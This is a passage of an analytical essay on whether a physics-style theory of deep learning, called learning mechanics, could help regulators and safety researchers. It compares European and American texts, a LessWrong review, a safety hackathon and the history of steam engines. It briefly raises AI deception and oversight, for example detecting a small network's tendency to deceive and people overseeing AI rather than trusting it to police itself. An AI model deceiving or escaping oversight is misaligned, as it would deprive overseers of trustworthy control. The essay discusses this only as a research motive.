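The network approaches the minimum if the sharpness *λ* is below 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, and overshoots by more at every step if *λ* is above that value. Simon and colleagues report that in typical networks trained on all the data at once, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/*η* and then stays near it. Theorists can explain why it stays there, since the overshooting pushes the weights toward flatter parts of the landscape, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

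This regularity is precise and surprising, and an engineer may find it useful. But a regulator can't learn from a model's sharpness whether the model will help someone make a weapon. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they say learning mechanics is the farthest from psychology. A regulator cares most about capabilities and goals, so nearly the whole safety argument depends on interpretability, although they present interpretability as only one avenue.

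Interpretability researchers make assumptions that Simon and colleagues would like to test mathematically:

- that each feature a network has learned corresponds to a direction in its internal signals,
- that features and the circuits connecting them sit in particular parts of the network,
- that only a few of them matter for any one input, and
- that complex computations consist of simpler parts.

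A theory could establish when these assumptions hold. Zdeborová's network of squared units, for instance, shows that the second can fail, and NTT's paper on sparse autoencoders shows why a wrong assumption matters in practice.

Simon and colleagues also want to explain how mechanisms form during training. They hope learning mechanics can help interpretability as evolution helps biology, where knowing how an organ arose makes it easier to understand. Such an explanation could help with safety if it let developers predict which kinds of training produce an unwanted mechanism.

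So far, though, ideas have mostly passed from interpretability to theory. For example, interpretability researchers found that networks trained on clock arithmetic (in which 9 + 5 is 2) represent the numbers as waves, and theorists then built models to explain this. Simon and colleagues still list how to define a feature mathematically among their ten open questions. This step in their argument is therefore a research plan, and they say only that theory "might" help in this way.

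The argument also has the same weakness as Mézard's argument from reliability. Simon and colleagues prefer average-case predictions to worst-case bounds, but a system that performs well on average can still fail in rare cases.

Daniel Kunin makes a better case in Imbue's interview *learning mechanics*. Bridge engineers design the bridge itself, so they can work out whether it will fall, whereas engineers who train a network choose the data, architecture and settings, and training then produces the network. A theory would connect these choices to the result. On this argument, the theory is useful before a dangerous system exists, and nobody has to read the system's thoughts afterwards.

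Under the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the learning rate and the starting weights with width so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Jamie Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the Golden Gate Bridge, which works only if one knows how strength changes with size. For safety, one would want to detect a tendency to deceive in a small network and predict whether a large one will share it. Simon and colleagues don't claim that the scaling theory can do this.

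### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues answer five objections to their project, and several of the answers affect the safety reason for studying machine learning. One objection is that researchers have failed to find a theory for decades. They reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, the field has grown, and major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a good answer for a scientist, but it would discourage a regulator who expects powerful systems within a few years.

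Other critics point out that theorists understand only systems much simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts are already useful, and cite scaling laws, rules for choosing settings, improved optimizers and methods for tracing an output back to the training data. The tracing methods could help an investigator learn why a model misbehaved. The others mainly help companies train large models more cheaply, so they serve the practical reason and may make the safety problem more urgent.

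Some people expect AI systems to understand themselves before humans do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and that people working with AI will probably make the breakthroughs. They add that people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can follow gives them "a foot in the door". This second safety argument doesn't depend on interpretability, but it would apply equally to a theory found by an AI system, provided people could follow and check it.

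In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the reviewer finds this last reply the weakest, largely because they doubt that present theory is useful. The reviewer reads the paper as a manifesto for a research agenda, and thinks it shows that there will be some theory but not that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer says most of the work so far explains facts that people already knew. They accept the rules for scaling settings as the main exception, but argue that engineers could have found them by experiment or with very simple models. Simon says in the Imbue interview that people used the technique a great deal around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reviewer, who has talked to engineers, reports that academic theories of this kind haven't helped them with language models. Neither names an engineer, and Simon has a stake in the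 answer. They seem to agree that the technique works but disagree about whether anyone needed a theory to find it.

The reviewer's most damaging criticism is that learning mechanics cannot explain the algorithms that any particular network has learned, "let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing". This matters for oversight because regulators have to judge particular models. A theory of how networks in general behave during training could help them decide which questions to ask, as a theory of metal fatigue helps an inspector decide where to look for cracks, but somebody would still have to inspect the model.

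In the discussion below the review, the reviewer cites simple models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. These models led to variants of sparse autoencoders that at least one leading AI company uses. This is the best evidence in the exchange that simplified models can help people interpret real networks. But the reviewer contrasts these models with the more elaborate mathematics of deep learning theory, so the example supports the use of simple models more than the methods of statistical physics.

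The reviewer's opponent in the discussion argues instead that if such sophisticated theory has explained so little about the largest models, the explanation probably lies in the data. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a friendlier reply, also singles out the lack of a satisfying theory of data, and says that correctly predicting scaling laws would be a sign that theorists have the right concepts. Mézard said in 2023 that a theory of learning has to include the structure of data, so physicists in Milan and theorists in the United States largely agree about what is missing.

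### Starting from physics and starting from safety

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), Daniel Roberts, then at MIT and the software company Salesforce, asks theoretical physicists to work on AI because their methods suit it. He first points out that there are 512 possible black-and-white images of nine pixels, and about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort them into two classes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If every sorting were equally likely, no learner could do better than memorize. Learning is possible only because the sortings people care about have structure.

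Physicists face the same problem and solve it with assumptions that remove most of the possibilities. In a theory of 100 particles where any group can interact, there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, possible interactions, too many to measure. If particles interact only in pairs, 4,950 remain. If they sit in a line and interact only with their neighbors, about 100 remain, and if the laws are also the same everywhere, a single number describes them all. Roberts calls this property sparsity and suggests that physicists look for it in neural networks.

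Roberts gives an example from his own research. The outputs of a randomly initialized network on different inputs are related, and in general the number of relations grows exponentially with the number of inputs *n*. In an infinitely wide network, only the roughly *n*² relations between pairs matter. Such a network doesn't learn features, so he adds the first correction for finite width, which involves groups of four inputs and roughly *n*⁴ relations. The size of the correction depends on the ratio of depth to width, and he concludes that a successful network needs a ratio that is small but not zero.

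This is sparse only compared with an exponential. For 60,000 training images, *n*⁴ is about 10¹⁹, far more than the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, which is Roberts's example of a network that people can't understand by reading its weights. He could answer that the theory is still simple because a few equations generate all these relations, but that would be little help to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

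Roberts gives scientific curiosity and the power of physicists' methods as his main reasons, and expects their work to directly affect the most advanced models. He mentions AI's danger to human existence once, in a footnote. He suggests there that people who worry about an agent with unlimited computing power should consider what kind of universe it would have to live in, since the laws of physics limit computation. This argument doesn't rebut worries about systems with large but finite computing power.

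In July 2025, several AI safety organizations ran a weekend hackathon for physicists that started from safety problems and asked which ones physicists could solve. The organizers' reason was that safety research, especially interpretability, had many experiments and too little theory. They also asked participants to consider which questions physics can't answer, and when a simplification such as Gaussian inputs becomes unreliable. Kunin and Eric Michaud, who later co-wrote the 2026 paper, were among the mentors, so the hackathon and the paper aren't independent.

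Starting from safety leads to a partly different list of problems. The hackathon's topics included interpretability, generalization, the structure of data and scaling laws, which also appear in the 2026 paper. But the organizers added the problem of putting numerical limits on what an AI system will do, including behavior that is rare but catastrophic. Roberts doesn't discuss this problem, and Simon and colleagues leave it out of their ten open questions. Physicists could approach it with large-deviation theory, a part of statistical physics used to calculate the probability of very unusual events. This work would be a better guide than learning curves to when a system can be trusted.

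### Steam engines and thermodynamics

European and American physicists both compare AI to the steam engine, but for different reasons. The Bologna signatories use the comparison to argue that understanding brings innovation. Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine as a precedent for technology that comes before its theory, and stress that thermodynamics explained much more than engines. Roberts mentions it in a footnote as evidence that physicists' methods work on artificial things. Jesse Hoogland, who works on AI safety and spoke at the hackathon, argues that people needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters, and that the same applies to AI, according to the summary of his talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025).

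The history of the steam engine gives little support to the hope that a theory will arrive in time, because engineers worked for more than a century without thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) gave the theory its lasting form around 1850.

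Simon and colleagues also mention the more encouraging example of flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and about fifteen years later Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that let engineers calculate the lift of a real wing. Counting from around 2010, when deep networks began to win contests, a delay as long as the airplane's would put a theory of deep learning at about now, and one as long as the steam engine's would put it in the 2120s. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to settle their ten open questions within a decade. Two cases are too few to say whether this is realistic, though researchers today can measure every weight in a network, an advantage over Carnot's contemporaries, who couldn't see molecules.

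Thermodynamics also did less for safety than Hoogland's comparison suggests. Steam engines were dangerous mainly because boilers burst. The US Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, before Clausius wrote about heat, and tightened the rules in 1852. Inspectors relied on pressure tests, valves and experiments with boilers. In 1865, when thermodynamics was well established, a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana still killed more than a thousand people.

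The theory even gave engineers a reason to take more risk. Carnot showed that the greatest possible efficiency of an engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern form, it is

1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C can turn at most 16 percent of the heat into work. With steam at 180°C the limit rises to 31 percent, but the pressure in the boiler is then about ten times that of the atmosphere. Anyone who follows the theory to save coal therefore has to build a stronger boiler. Learning mechanics has a similar problem if it makes large models cheaper to train before it makes them easier to oversee.

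The history of steam thus weakens the claim that one can't regulate what one can't describe. It also suggests a better argument for theory, which Simon and colleagues don't make. Governments could learn from boiler explosions because each one was visible and killed a limited number of people. If an AI system could fail in a way too large to recover from, people would need to predict the failure because they couldn't learn about it by trial and error. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such failures are, which a comparison with steam engines can't show.

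Unlike the others, Hoogland uses singular learning theory, which comes from statistics and relates the data a network has seen to the structures that form inside it. He wants to use it for interpretability and for alignment, by choosing training data that lead to the intended behavior. Simon and colleagues think this research shares their goal. Like the teacher-student model, singular learning theory can't determine which data express what people intend.

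### Europe and the United States

Comparing an American mission statement from 2025 with a European essay from 2020 accounts for much of the impression that American texts give safety reasons more often than European ones. The table compares texts of the same kind.

| Kind of text | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Mézard, 2023: a new problem for physics; reliability, without mention of harm | None compared |
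| Essay asking physicists to join | Zdeborová, 2020: explaining generalization, curiosity; no mention of harm | Roberts, 2021: curiosity and the power of physicists' methods; existential risk in a footnote |
| Collective statement | Bologna manifesto, 2025: understanding, European resilience, energy; AI that won't harm people | Simon and colleagues, 2026: understanding, better engineering; regulation, oversight and control |
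| Nobel laureate's public remarks | Parisi, 2026: studying AI in depth to manage its risks | Hopfield, 2024: understanding AI well enough to know its limits |
| Statement of a funded organization | None; the proposed center doesn't exist yet | IAIFI, 2020: trustworthy tools; Simons Collaboration, 2025: an alarming gap in understanding; NTT, 2025: trust, safety and control |

The first row has a gap. The earlier comparison of reviews left out the obvious American candidate, the 2020 review by Yasaman Bahri and co-authors, so it doesn't show whether reviews differ between the continents.

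In the three rows with entries on both sides, the texts are largely similar. Neither essay argues from safety, both collective statements do, and both laureates want research because they are uneasy about the technology. The date explains part of this, since the two essays came out before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the other four texts after it. Mézard is an exception, because he argued from the danger of a misread STOP sign in 2018, earlier than any of the American texts. The kind of text also matters, since Mézard's 2023 overview and Huang and Deng's 2026 review don't argue from harm to people even though they appeared after ChatGPT.

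Funders explain some of the remaining differences, such as the emphasis on American competitiveness at IAIFI's launch, on European resilience in Bologna and on trust at NTT. Imbue is a less obvious case. It says it supports Simon and colleagues because a science of deep learning will make AI systems "easier to build openly, and harder to monopolize". Parisi also fears a monopoly, but he wants a public center to prevent it, while Imbue is a private company that builds open tools. Imbue also says its tools help people stay in control as AI becomes more capable, so the safety reason suits its business too.

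One difference remains, in how they treat safety. Simon and colleagues give safety as a reason for the theory itself and explain how the theory would help. The Bologna signatories give it only as a reason for a center. Mézard and Zecchina call the control of algorithms crucial but don't explain how theory would lead to it.

Contact with safety researchers may explain this, though that is a guess. Simon and colleagues address safety researchers as readers, thank them for comments, and note that mechanistic interpretability has close ties to Anthropic and to the AI safety community. Several of them work in or near San Francisco, where much of that community is based, while the European physicists are surrounded mostly by other physicists and mathematicians. The two groups are far from fully separate. Simon and colleagues also thank Zdeborová and Bruno Loureiro for feedback, and they cite solvable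 models from Lausanne, Paris and Trieste as evidence that a theory is emerging. European results therefore support the American argument from control, whether or not the Europeans would make it themselves.

The remaining difference also rests on very little evidence. The 2026 paper has fourteen authors, but they developed it together, so it represents one shared view. A single European paper that connected solvable models to oversight in the same detail would remove the difference.
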